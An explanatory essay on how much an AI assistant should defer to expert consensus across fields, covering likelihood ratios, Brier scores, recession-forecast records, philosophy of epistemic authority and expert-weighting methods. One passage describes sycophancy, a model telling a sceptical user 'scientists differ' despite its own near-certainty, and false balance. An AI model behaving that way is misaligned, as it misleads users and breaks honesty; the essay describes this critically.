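# How much an AI assistant should defer to expert consensus in fields with different track records

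## What it means for an assistant to defer to experts

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions in ordinary language. Many of the questions people ask it are ones that researchers have studied for decades and mostly agree on. The question here is how much weight the assistant should give that agreement when it answers. Well before assistants existed, philosophers were debating the related question of what a layperson should believe on learning what an expert thinks. Assistants add further complications, as does the fact that expert consensus has held up better in some fields than in others.

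A user might ask an assistant whether people are causing global warming, whether there will be a recession next year, whether processed meat causes cancer, or whether a stent (a small mesh tube that holds a narrowed artery open) will lengthen their life. There are experts on all four questions, but each question calls for a different kind of claim, and experts can be good at one kind and poor at another.

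The warming question is about the cause of something that has already happened, so scientists can test rival explanations, such as changes in the sun's output, against the existing temperature record. Answering "How hot will it be in 2100?" requires a conditional forecast, which is a prediction of what will happen if stated conditions hold, in this case a given level of emissions.

An assistant asked for the chance of a recession next year needs to handle the experts' numbers carefully. The Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026) reports that 32 forecasters put the average chance that US output (GDP) would shrink at 21.5% for the first quarter of 2027, 22.0% for the second and 20.8% for the third. A recession normally means a longer and broader decline, so an assistant that answered "22%" would be giving the experts' number for a different question.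 Even the chance that output shrinks in at least one of the three quarters could be anywhere from 22%, if the declines always come together, to about 64%, if they never do. The estimates can also change quickly. Between one survey and the next, the panel cut its estimate for the third quarter of 2026 from 25.1% to 13.3%. Chinn (2026), in *November Survey of Professional Forecasters on GDP Growth*, summed up the following survey as continued growth with a low probability of negative growth.

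The processed meat question is about what would change if people ate less of it, so a useful answer estimates the size of the causal effect. The World Health Organization's cancer agency classed processed meat as a cause of cancer in 2015, but its classes grade the strength of the evidence, so a small effect and a large one fall in the same class if the evidence for both is strong. If a food raised a 5% lifetime risk by a fifth (the figures are invented), the risk would become 6%, and both "20% more cancer" and "one extra case per hundred people" would be correct. Researchers also can't assign thousands of people to eat processed meat for decades, so the estimates rely on comparing people who chose their own diets and differ in other ways.

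A user who asks the stent question wants advice. EconoTimes' *Study Finds No Significant Long-Term Survival Difference in Stable Coronary Disease* (2026) describes a trial of 5,179 patients in which estimated mortality after 11 years was 25.8% for those who started with an invasive procedure and 26.9% for those who started with medicines, a difference that was not statistically significant. Swain (2026), in *No clinical benefit for PCI in stable coronary artery disease*, reported that in an older trial, COURAGE, opening the artery did not reduce deaths or heart attacks among veterans followed for up to 25 years, the same result as in 2007 and 2015.

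So for a patient like those in the trials, the literal answer is probably no, but that may still be poor advice. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Invasive strategy no better than medical therapy alone for survival*, noted that in the 5,179-patient trial the invasive approach improved quality of life related to angina (chest pain from the heart) for about four years. About a quarter of the patients who began on medicines alone later had a procedure because of symptoms or an emergency. The trial also excluded people with unacceptable angina or a recent heart attack. Someone who gets chest pain on the stairs might sensibly want a stent even though it will not prolong their life. Advice combines an estimate of the treatment's effects with facts about the person and what the person wants, and cardiologists have no special authority over what the person wants.

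### What agreement is worth

*Expert consensus* means broad agreement among the people who study a question, such as 95 out of 100 climate researchers giving the same answer. It differs from an official body's statement, since a committee of 15 can issue a guideline that half the field doubts. An average can also look like a consensus when there is none. The Philadelphia Fed asked its panel of forecasters for the natural rate of unemployment, the rate at which the economy is in equilibrium. The median answer was 4.25%, but only half of the 24 who replied use the concept in their forecasts.

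*Deference* means moving one's belief towards an expert's because the expert holds it, rather than because of the expert's reasons. Someone who thinks a claim is 50% likely, hears that a specialist puts it at 90%, and moves to 80% without hearing any arguments has deferred. Pablo (2023), in a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends the idea to people who know the expert's reasons and find them unpersuasive. Philosophers disagree about how far to move. On one view, the expert's belief replaces the layperson's own reasons, so the layperson should also end up at 90%. On the other, the layperson weighs the expert's belief together with everything else they know, and could end up higher or lower than 90%. Both views need an account of who counts as an authority. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022) ties authority to a person's favourable relation to things like true belief, knowledge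 and understanding.

Anyone who treats expert agreement as evidence needs its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the agreement is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the experts in some field reach consensus on 90% of the true claims they consider and 30% of the false ones. The ratio is 3. A person who starts at even odds should then go to 3 to 1, or 75%, and a person who starts at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) should go to 3 to 9, or 25%. If the experts agreed on only 3% of false claims, the ratio would be 30, and the same two people should end up at about 97% and 77%. Much of the dispute over deference is about how often experts would agree on a claim even if it were false, a figure nobody can look up.

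The obvious way to estimate it is from a *track record*, meaning how a field's past claims of a given kind fared when later events or better studies tested them. If 40 past claims got a proper test and 30 survived, the record is 75%. That figure depends heavily on which claims are counted. The group of past cases used to compute a record is its *reference class*. For the stent question, it might be claims about stents, about cardiology, or about medicine as a whole.

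### Scoring a forecast

Forecasts are the easiest claims to grade. *Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated forecaster makes 100 claims with 80% confidence, about 80 turn out true. The *base rate* is how often something happens in general. If GDP shrank in 20 of the past 100 quarters, the base rate of a quarter with shrinking GDP would be 20%.

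The standard score for forecasts that come as probabilities is the *Brier score*, the mean squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Over N forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. The survey panel gave a 21.5% chance that GDP would shrink in the first quarter of 2027. Suppose a pessimist had said 60%. If GDP shrinks, the panel scores (0.215 − 1)² = 0.616 and the pessimist (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If GDP grows, the panel scores 0.046 and the pessimist 0.36. One of them will look better after a single quarter whichever way GDP moves, so the comparison means little until there are many quarters to average.

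*Skill* is how much better a forecast does than a simple rule, such as always predicting the usual outcome or always quoting the base rate. If two of ten quarters are bad, a forecaster who gives a 20% chance of a bad quarter every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. A rival who says 60% before each bad quarter and 10% before each good one scores 0.04. The usual formula for skill is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to the simple rule's score, which gives the rival 1 − 0.04/0.16 = 0.75 and the base-rate forecaster zero. The rival is less well calibrated, because every quarter given a 60% chance of being bad was bad, but is far more useful.

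Researchers can calculate scores like these only where experts state probabilities and the outcome eventually becomes known. Experts seldom attach probabilities to explanations. For medical advice, researchers can instead count *reversals*, cases in which a later, better study overturned an established practice or piece of advice. The records of the four fields are therefore in different units, which makes them hard to rank.

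### How an assistant differs from a private person

An assistant gives much the same answer to everyone who asks, so trusting the wrong expert can mislead many people at once. Suppose 1,000 people consult 1,000 separate advisers, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong. About 100 people get bad advice, and the others can notice the errors. If all 1,000 consult a single assistant with the same error rate, the expected number of misled people is still 100, but there is a one-in-ten chance that all 1,000 are misled together. The assistant could do this damage either by repeating a mistaken consensus or by contradicting a sound one.

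The assistant's own judgement also partly reflects the expert opinions it is weighing, because language models learn from text that includes a lot of published opinion. Suppose a model would have given a claim a 50% chance without reading the experts, and reading them (at a likelihood ratio of 3) raised that to 75%. If the model now adjusts for the consensus, it applies the same ratio again and reaches 90% with no new evidence.

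Repeated coverage of a single trial makes this worse. NYU Langone Health's press release *Routine Invasive Procedures for Stable Heart Disease Offer No Long-Term Survival Advantage* (2026) announced the results of the 5,179-patient trial on November 7, and EconoTimes and Levin-Scherz covered the same trial within the week, so the three texts count as one piece of evidence. The COURAGE follow-up, which came out that weekend, is separate evidence, but a system that weighted findings by how often they appear in print would have trouble distinguishing it from more coverage of the first trial.

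When an assistant says "Processed meat raises the risk of bowel cancer," users can't tell from the wording whether it is reporting what researchers hold or giving its own assessment of the studies. This matters less for people who treat the answer as a rough pointer, but not everyone does. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reviews research that found users range from treating AI as an instrument to deferring to it almost totally. It cites a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning.

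*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues that an AI's output should be a contributory reason, which a person weighs with their other reasons, and not a replacement for their own judgement. That seems right, but users may be unable to do this weighing correctly. A patient who has heard a cardiologist's view and then asks an assistant for a second opinion may get the cardiologists' view again in different words. Treating it as an additional reason would count the same experts twice, and the patient can't know this unless the assistant makes clear where its answer came from.

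### Believing, saying and recommending

An assistant can defer to experts in what it believes, says or recommends, and people discussing deference often switch between these meanings. *Belief* is shorthand for the probability a language model would give if accuracy were the only thing at stake. The assistant's *statements* are the text the user reads, including which views it mentions and how confident it sounds. Its *recommendations* are the courses of action it advises.

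A model's confidence in a claim, what it says about the claim, and what it recommends can differ without being inconsistent. Suppose a model thinks there is a 60% chance that experts are right that a cheap precaution prevents an illness. It could say that most researchers believe the precaution works, but that the evidence is weaker than their agreement suggests. It could also recommend the precaution, because little is lost if the experts are wrong. In the stent example, by contrast, a model could be nearly certain about the stent's effect on survival and still recommend nothing until it knows how much the chest pain bothers the user.

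Some gaps between a model's own estimate and what it says are faults. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to want. A model that puts 99% on human-caused warming but tells a sceptical user that "scientists differ" has changed its answer without new evidence. *False balance*, presenting a well-supported position and a poorly supported one as equally credible, misleads in a similar way even when every sentence is true. A model that reports a consensus accurately while its own estimate runs against it is a harder case, because the report is true but the user will probably take it for the model's opinion. AI laboratories publish rules for their models, and such rules are easier to write for speech and advice than for belief, which outsiders can only infer from the output.

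There are five broad answers to how much weight an assistant should give experts. The simplest is to follow the consensus in every field, because neither a user nor a model is likely to identify in advance where the experts are wrong. The second is to give a consensus less weight when the field's past claims of that kind have held up poorly. The third is to consider how the agreement formed, since a hundred researchers who reached a view independently are better evidence than a hundred who took it from the same two papers. The fourth is to judge the studies and arguments directly, and say so when the assistant thinks the experts are wrong. The fifth is to report who believes what, and why, and let the user decide who is right.

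## The case for following expert consensus in every field

The case for following expert consensus in every field begins with the fact that people can check very little for themselves. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, gave examples of things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct. He argued that these beliefs were rational because he had good reason to think other people had done the research. Otherwise, he argued, most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

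Researchers depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists collected the data, and five groups in different places analysed it, measuring 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig concluded that where experts exist, a layperson should usually not make up their own mind. Laypeople can raise objections, but only someone with training can tell whether an objection is any good. A bad objection may still seem good to the person who raised it long after the experts have correctly rejected it.

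### Why a fixed rule makes fewer mistakes

Someone who overrides the experts has to be right about the question and also right that the experts are wrong in this case. The second judgement is usually weaker, because the outsider makes it with the same limited knowledge that produced the disagreement.

Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, compared choosing between expert opinion and one's own judgement to choosing between two measuring devices, one accurate 80% of the time and the other 60%. Anyone who could use only one would pick the more accurate device, even if the other were their own eyes. People can consult both experts and their own judgement, but overriding the experts can still make them less accurate. Suppose experts and an outsider answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions with 80% and 60% accuracy, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree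 on about 44 questions, and the experts will be right on about 32 of those. An outsider who always follows the experts gets 80 right. One who overrides them on 11 of the 44, picked at random, gains 3 correct answers and loses 8 on average, for a total of 75.

To beat 80, the outsider has to be right in more than half of the cases where they override the experts, but they are right in only 12 of the 44 cases where they disagree (27%). They therefore need a warning sign that is more than about 2.7 times as common when the experts are wrong as when they are right. Finding the experts' reasoning unconvincing can't be that sign, because the outsider already disagrees with them in all 44 cases.

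Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018), quotes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz making a similar point about people who compromise by giving an authority's opinion some extra weight. They make mistakes only as often as the authority does when the extra weight changes their minds, but at their own higher rate when it doesn't. Linda Zagzebski, whose book *Epistemic Authority* (2012) applied Raz's ideas to belief, supported his argument with guessing experiments. If a light flashes green 75% of the time, rats always bet on green and are right 75% of the time. People try to match the pattern by betting on green three times in four, which should make them right only about 62.5% of the time.

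Huemer opposed compromise because people tend to give their own impressions too much weight. He asked his readers, who were mostly professors, to imagine a student who has passed a critical thinking course, carefully studies a disputed theory in ethics, and reports that it is correct. Few professors would adopt the theory on the student's word. If the student's method isn't reliable enough to convince them, it is hard to see why they should tell the student to rely on it.

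Lewis (2017) argued in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that a person's own conviction should count for no more than the opinion of one other equally well-informed person, and for less than an expert's. He answered the objection that experts are often biased by asking whether the objector is any better. Economists may have ideological biases, but so do amateurs, who also know less economics. Lewis thought that even people with a reputation for catching expert errors are right more often than chance but less than half the time when they disagree with experts. This was his impression, not a count, but it is consistent with the arithmetic. An outsider who raised their success rate when overriding experts from 27% to 40% would have a real talent, but would still get more answers right by following the experts.

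These arguments assume an ordinary outsider. Huemer stipulated a person with no exceptional cognitive advantages, which may not describe an AI system that is itself expert in the subject. He also accepted that people may do better thinking for themselves if bias has kept many experts from seriously assessing the arguments. To rely on this exception, a person would need evidence that bias has had this effect and that they are less biased than the experts.

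Applying the rule to itself is also awkward. According to Huemer, most philosophers who study the matter favour critical thinking, so deferring to them would mean giving up the rule. Huemer answered that he was writing to persuade those experts, who could then advise everyone else. Lewis exempted the rule from itself and admitted that this was inelegant. Neither answer is very satisfying, but the rule could still lead people to accurate beliefs about nutrition even if it can't be used to justify itself.

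### Replacing one's own reasons

Zagzebski took the idea of *preemption* from Raz. As Lackey quotes her, a preemptive reason is one that "replaces other reasons the subject has", so the layperson should not weigh the authority's belief against their own evidence. The layperson still knows the other reasons, just as a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it still knows that they are in a hurry, but doesn't weigh the hurry against the likely fine. If the authority had believed the opposite, the layperson would have had the same reason to believe the opposite. Zagzebski thought people could justifiably treat someone as an authority in this way if they conscientiously judged that they were more likely to reach the truth by doing so than by working things out alone.

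An assistant that learned much of what it knows from expert writing would avoid the double counting described earlier if it used preemption, because it would replace its own estimate with the experts' estimate.

Lackey objected that preemption leaves no way to notice an authority's absurd mistake. She imagined a pastor who tells a churchgoer that women are morally inferior to men. Everything else the churchgoer knows about women makes the claim outrageous, but preemption sets that evidence aside. Zagzebski had considered a doctor who orders a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life. She answered that the patient is surer that the dose is too high than that the doctor is a good guide, so the doctor stops being an authority. Lackey replied that some people keep trusting an authority whatever it teaches, and that comparing the authority's claims with one's background knowledge is just weighing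 evidence.

Preemption remains disputed. Grundmann argues in *Preemptive Authority* (2019) that it can survive outrageous expert judgements, while *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues* (2016) contends that political authority and authority over belief are too different for Raz's argument to apply to both. Lackey seems right about strict replacement, because an assistant that reads a dosing guideline with a misplaced decimal point needs to be able to notice the error.

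But the case for deference loses little if preemption fails. As Lackey pointed out, a person could still follow the experts every time by giving their opinion enough weight to outweigh any other reasons. She thought it would be better to follow them except when one is certain they are wrong, or when their claim is highly doubtful. How well this rule works depends on who applies it. It handles the 4,000 pills easily, but it would also let many people reject expert advice on vaccines because they are certain the experts are wrong.

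An assistant that defers fully to experts can also take into account facts they haven't heard. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, held that someone who defers completely to an adviser should believe roughly what they expect the adviser would believe after learning any extra evidence they have. If a guideline recommends penicillin and the user mentions an allergy to it, a fully deferential assistant would recommend what doctors would prescribe for someone with that allergy.

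### Finding the experts

None of this helps a person who can't tell who the experts are. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could choose between two supposed experts who contradict each other. He listed five possible sources of evidence:

- the arguments the two give for their own views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- how other experts rate them, including through formal credentials
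- their interests and biases
- their track records

Novices usually can't check the premises of a technical argument. They may notice that only one side answers every objection, but a well-coached speaker can seem better informed than they are. The number of experts who agree is misleading if most of them are copying one leader. Experts' interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cited a study of research reports on cancer drugs in which 38% of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A bias shared by a whole field is much harder for an outsider to see.

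Goldman thought track records might be the best of the five sources. A novice today can't tell whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will know. If someone repeatedly predicts such events correctly, a novice can infer that the person must have special knowledge, even without sharing it. This method is easiest to use when predictions can be checked soon. Anyone can compare an economist's forecast for next year with what happened, but for a forecast about 2100, today's novice has to judge the forecasters by their earlier predictions. Goldman noted that jurors can't look up the records of rival witnesses. An assistant with a search tool can sometimes look up experts' records.

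People can also defer to the wrong field. Lewis gave the example of someone in the early 1940s asking whether there would soon be explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones. Specialists in explosives would probably have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes.

Levy (2022), in *Bad Beliefs*, argues that people who reject climate science or vaccines mostly get there the same way as people who accept them, by deferring to sources they have reason to trust, but the sources they rely on are unreliable. They are responding to what he calls higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable the direct evidence is and how other people respond to it. If Levy is right, urging them to think for themselves won't help much. He would rather improve the environment in which they decide whom to trust, for instance by making it harder for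 non-experts to look like experts. An assistant that presented a diet influencer and a panel of nutrition researchers as equally credible would make that environment worse.

### When the field has a poor record

A poor expert may still be the best one available. Hardwig argued that even a layperson who relies on a lesser expert gets a better opinion than their own. Suppose the consensus of nutrition researchers is right on only 60% of yes-or-no questions, a typical user's guesses are right on 50%, and the claims in a popular diet book are right on 45% (all three figures are invented). The consensus is still the best of the three sources, and a user who learns about its record has no reason to believe the book instead, because the researchers' errors don't make the book more accurate.

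The margin is much smaller than in Huemer's example. If the researchers are right 60% of the time and the user 50%, again with unrelated errors, they disagree on half of all questions, and the researchers are right in 30 of every 50 disagreements. A warning sign now justifies overriding the researchers if it is even slightly more than 1.5 times as common when they are wrong as when they are right. A fixed rule is therefore harder to defend in weak fields, where the choice of rule matters most, than in strong fields, where few people are looking for an alternative.

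The argument can also fail completely. Hardwig's claim that experts are less likely to be wrong applies to questions that sustained inquiry helps to settle, and some questions may not be of that kind. Goldman cited a 1994 critique by Robyn Dawes that cast serious doubt on the expertise of mental health professionals, despite their many credentials. Simple rules can also outperform experts. If a panel of economic forecasters does worse than the base rate, a user who has never studied economics can make better forecasts by quoting that rate.

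A defender could reply that the statisticians who compiled the base rate are experts too, so the user is still deferring to experts. Lewis similarly argued that discrediting one group of experts often just reveals a better group to follow. That is reasonable, but nobody would know to switch from the forecasters to the statisticians without checking the forecasters' record, so the choice of whom to follow still depends largely on track records.

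### What uniform deference requires

Uniform deference means being equally willing, in every field, to accept what experts say and to adopt their own confidence in each claim. If climate researchers are 99% sure of one claim and nutrition researchers are 60% sure of another, a deferential assistant would state the climate claim without qualification and call the nutrition claim the researchers' best guess.

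The right response is less clear when experts say they are 90% sure but such claims turn out true only 60% of the time. Zagzebski's view is that the layperson should adopt the authority's belief, presumably with its 90% confidence. Huemer compares experts to measuring devices, which implies that confidence should match their reliability of 60%. Huemer's version is more sensible, but it needs a track record to supply the number. Under Huemer's version, the assistant still never concludes that a consensus is probably wrong, whereas someone who weighs the consensus against other evidence sometimes will. The person in the earlier example, for instance, started at 10% and moved only to 25% on hearing that the experts agreed.

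People can follow expert consensus and still look for experts' mistakes. Lewis distinguished how likely a claim seems to someone judging for themselves from how likely they think it is after taking everyone else's opinion into account. A researcher can usefully spend years on a theory they admit is probably false, because it might turn out to be right. An assistant could likewise help that researcher build the best possible case against a consensus while telling other users that the consensus is probably correct.

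When experts have no consensus, there is nothing to follow. Lewis pointed to a poll of 38 economists who split fairly evenly on whether a minimum wage would reduce employment among low-skilled workers, and he advised having little confidence in any answer in such cases. Hardwig and Huemer would have laypeople suspend judgement.

Sometimes experts agree but say they aren't confident. An assistant can adopt their low confidence, but following the consensus doesn't settle what it should recommend. Suppose a user has an offer from a construction company and wants to know whether the economy will hold up. The assistant can report the forecasters' estimate of about a 21% or 22% chance that output will fall in any one quarter. Whether that is too much risk depends on the user's savings and how much they dislike their present job.

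## The case for weighting each consensus by its record

The user with the job offer now has the forecasters' estimate but doesn't know how accurate such estimates have been. On the second view of deference, an assistant should check their past accuracy and give each consensus only as much weight as its record justifies. It might defer more to one field than another, even if the experts in both were equally confident.

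Supporters of this view and of uniform deference agree that experts deserve trust because they are more often right. Under the definition in *Accuracy, Deference, and Chance*, a person trusts someone on a question only when they expect that person to be more accurate about it than they are. Supporters of uniform deference expect this of experts in general, while supporters of weighting by record want to see past results for the kind of claim in question.

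### From a record to a likelihood ratio

The calculation uses the likelihood ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds of a claim are its odds before we hear from the experts, and the posterior odds are its odds afterwards. The ratio of posterior to prior odds is unknown for most scientific claims, but people can estimate it for repeated forecasts because they can see within a year or two which ones were wrong.

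An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, compared growth forecasts for 63 countries with actual growth between 1992 and 2014. Their data cover 1,306 country-years (one country in one year), and they count the 153 in which output fell as recessions. The private forecasts come from Consensus Economics, which publishes them monthly. An and colleagues used the average forecast, so "the consensus predicted a recession" means only that average predicted growth was below zero.

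| Date and content of the forecast | Recession followed | No recession followed | Risk of recession | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before: recession | 5 | 8 | 38% | 4.7 |
| April of the year before: no recession | 148 | 1,145 | 11.4% | 0.97 |
| October of the year itself: recession | 118 | 33 | 78% | 27 |
| October of the year itself: no recession | 35 | 1,120 | 3% | 0.24 |

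Without a forecast, the risk of a recession is 153 in 1,306 (11.7%), or odds of 153 to 1,153. In April of the year before, the consensus predicted 5 of the 153 recessions (3.3%) and wrongly predicted one for 8 of the 1,153 other years (0.7%). It was therefore about 4.7 times as likely to predict a recession before a recession as before other years. When the consensus predicts a recession, multiplying the original odds by 4.7 gives odds of 5 to 8, or a 38% risk.

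In April of the year before, a prediction of growth was almost as common ahead of recessions (96.7%) as ahead of other years (99.3%). Hearing that prediction lowers the risk of recession only from 11.7% to 11.4%, so a user deciding about next year's job would learn almost nothing from it. By October of the forecast year itself, the risk is 78% after a prediction of recession and 3% after a prediction of growth.

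Someone who deferred uniformly to expert consensus would have taken the April warning to mean that a recession was coming. Based on the forecasters' record, a recession was still less likely than not, but more than three times as likely as usual. An assistant that weighed this record could tell the user that the forecasters are probably wrong, but that their warning is still a good reason to keep some savings.

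An assistant that keeps the prior separate from the ratio can also adjust the prior for each case. If other evidence already put the risk at 25%, an April warning would raise it to about 61%. This assumes that the forecasters hadn't used that evidence and that their warnings are as informative in weak economies as in others.

Multiplying ratios goes wrong when two sets of forecasts largely repeat each other. The International Monetary Fund's April forecasts predicted 6 of the 153 recessions and raised 14 false alarms, for a ratio of about 3.2. If the IMF and the private forecasters both predicted a recession, multiplying their ratios would give a risk of about 67%. But An and colleagues found that the two sets of forecasts were virtually identical, so the second warning raises the risk much less than multiplying would.

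### Why accuracy misleads

The April consensus was right in 1,150 of 1,306 cases, or 88.1%. Someone who said "no recession" every time would have been right in 1,153, or 88.3%. The forecasters were accurate mostly because recessions are uncommon.

Measuring skill removes this advantage. A yes-or-no forecast amounts to a probability of 1 or 0, so its Brier score is the share of forecasts that were wrong. The April consensus made 156 errors and the simple rule made 153, which gives a skill of 1 − 156/153, or about −0.02. In October the consensus made 68 errors, for a skill of 0.56.

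Forecasters missed nearly every recession, so a forecast of growth cuts the risk only from 11.7% to 11.4%. An assistant that confused accuracy with the likelihood ratio could badly mislead a user. If forecasters were right 88.1% of the time whether or not a recession was coming, their answers would have a likelihood ratio of about 7.4 in either direction, and a forecast of growth would cut the risk to about 1.8%.

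Negative skill doesn't make a forecast worthless, though, since the rare April warnings still carried real information.

The forecasters' actual numbers may be more informative than whether they predicted a recession. By October of the year before, they had lowered their growth forecasts ahead of 134 of the 153 recessions, even though the average forecast was still above zero in 139 cases. To judge how strongly a cut points to a recession, an assistant would also need to know how often forecasters make one before a year without a recession. An and colleagues found that forecasts for all years taken together also drifted down over time, so some cuts are routine.

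How far a forecast misses matters too. In January 2008 the consensus was that the US economy would grow by about 3% in 2009, but it shrank by about 3%.

### Short records

The 38% figure for April comes from only 13 warnings, so a little luck can make forecasters look much better or worse than they are.

The usual remedy is *shrinkage*, which pulls a short record towards a starting guess. Suppose someone has no idea how reliable a field is and treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After seeing *s* correct claims out of *n*, their estimate for the next claim should be:

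(s + 1) / (n + 2)

One way to estimate how often a field's consensus is right is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to its record. A field with 8 right out of 10 then gets 9/12, or 75%, and one with 80 right out of 100 gets 81/102, or 79%. Both had a raw score of 80%, but the adjustment changes the score less for the longer record. The longer record also leaves less doubt about the true rate, which has a 95% chance of being between about 48% and 94% for the first field and between about 71% and 87% for the second.

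A uniform prior isn't always sensible. Applied to the April warnings, it gives 6/15, or 40%, which is further from the base rate than the raw 38%, because it starts from a 50% chance that a predicted recession will happen. A sceptic would start from the base rate of 11.7%, as if the warnings contained no information. If that starting guess had the weight of ten cases, the estimate would be (5 + 1.17)/(13 + 10), or 27%. For the 151 October warnings, the same adjustment only lowers the risk from 78% to 74%.

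The data don't determine the weight of ten cases. Someone could choose two or fifty, and when the record is short, that choice can matter as much as the record.

### Testing experts on questions with known answers

Sometimes researchers can build a record on purpose. In the 1980s Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed the *classical model*, which weights experts by how well they answer test questions from their own field. The experts don't know the answers when they respond, but the person running the study knows them or will learn them later.

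*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a study of foodborne illness. Inspectors had tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef for salmonella in 2016, and 48 experts had to estimate how many were positive. Each gave a middle estimate and a range they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer, which was 200.

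The model then scores each expert in two ways. *Statistical accuracy* measures how plausible the expert's results would be if their stated probabilities were right. If an expert's 90% ranges had a 90% chance of containing the answer, three or more misses in ten questions would happen about 7% of the time, and seven or more about once in 110,000 times. The second score, *informativeness*, is higher for narrower ranges. An expert who said that between 0 and 11,277 samples were positive would certainly be right but would provide no useful information.

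The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, but gives no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff. The analyst then uses the weights to combine the experts' probabilities on the questions that matter, such as how fast an ice sheet will melt.

Weights would naturally do well on the questions used to calculate them, so they need to be tested on other questions. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) calculated weights from 80% of the test questions in each of 33 studies and tried them on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. The weighted combination had a better overall score than a simple average of the experts' probabilities in 26 of the studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and the weighted combination scored better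 in 42.

The advantage came from narrower ranges, not better statistical accuracy. In the 49 studies, the weighted combinations had an average accuracy score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly accurate assessor would average 0.5, so neither score is bad, but someone who mainly wants to avoid bad surprises might reasonably prefer equal weights.

Earlier tests were less favourable. Colson and Cooke report that Clemen removed one question at a time and predicted it using weights based on the others. He found that weighting won in only 9 of 14 studies, which was not statistically significant. Two later analyses using the same technique had conflicting results. Colson and Cooke think the technique is unfair to weighting, and illustrate this with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other 20%, so they get equal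 weight and the combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail from the record makes the first expert look four times as good as the second, and the new combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. The objection is sound, but Cooke was testing his own method, and the results depend on which test is used.

Cooke and colleagues also checked whether the differences between experts were due to luck, such as one of them being tired that day. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies. A test can therefore identify experts who are better than others at judging their own uncertainty.

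Weighting may matter less than asking experts for ranges. In the 49 studies, averaging the experts' middle estimates gave typical errors 1.46 times as large as combining their full ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as the best weighted version. These ratios suggest that weighting itself cut errors by only about 12%. Even that figure may be too high, because the weights were set and tested on the same questions.

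Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, tried a similar method with language models in place of human experts. They replaced Cooke's two scores with a simpler one, the average probability (a geometric mean) that a model assigned to the correct answers on test questions in a subject. A model's weight in that subject is proportional to this score, so a model that averaged 80% gets twice the weight of one that averaged 40%.

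On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, a weighted combination of seven models of mixed quality got 87.8% right. An equal average got 83.8%, but the best single model got 88.0%. With three leading models, weighting improved on equal averaging by only two percentage points.

The gain was much larger when reliability varied by subject. Zheng and Zhang added to three real models five artificial experts that were confidently wrong about economics but generally reliable elsewhere. An equally weighted average got 67% of the economics questions right. Weighting by overall record got 85%, and weighting by record in economics got 89%.

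These experiments show that performance on known questions can help predict performance on similar ones, but not that an assistant can compare whole fields this way. Cooke's experts all answered the same questions, whereas economists and nutrition researchers have records on different questions of unequal difficulty.

### Knowing more and reasoning better

A good record can come from having more facts or from drawing better conclusions from them. In *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, Hall (2004) called experts of the first kind *database experts* and experts of the second kind *analyst experts*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance* quotes his description of an analyst expert as "particularly good at evaluating the relevance of one proposition to another". Hall was writing about objective chance, such as the chance that a radioactive atom decays,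 but the distinction applies to people too.

The two kinds of expert call for different rules. Suppose P is the listener's probability and E is the listener's own evidence:

- Database expert: P(claim, given that the expert's probability is x) = x
- Analyst expert: P(claim, given E and that the expert's probability in light of E is x) = x

The listener can copy a database expert's number, because that expert already knows everything relevant that the listener knows. With an analyst expert, the listener has to work out what the expert would say after hearing the listener's evidence, as in the penicillin example.

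Elga described the same split using a weather forecaster. A drunk forecaster may have all the data and still draw the wrong conclusion. A sober forecaster who doesn't know that someone has been seeding the clouds reasons well, but her 5% chance of rain is still too low.

Forecasters' record on recessions seems to depend largely on how much data they have. The ratio for a warning rose from 4.7 in April of one year to 27 in October of the next. Forecasters can't have become that much better at reasoning in 18 months, but by October they had seen most of the year's data.

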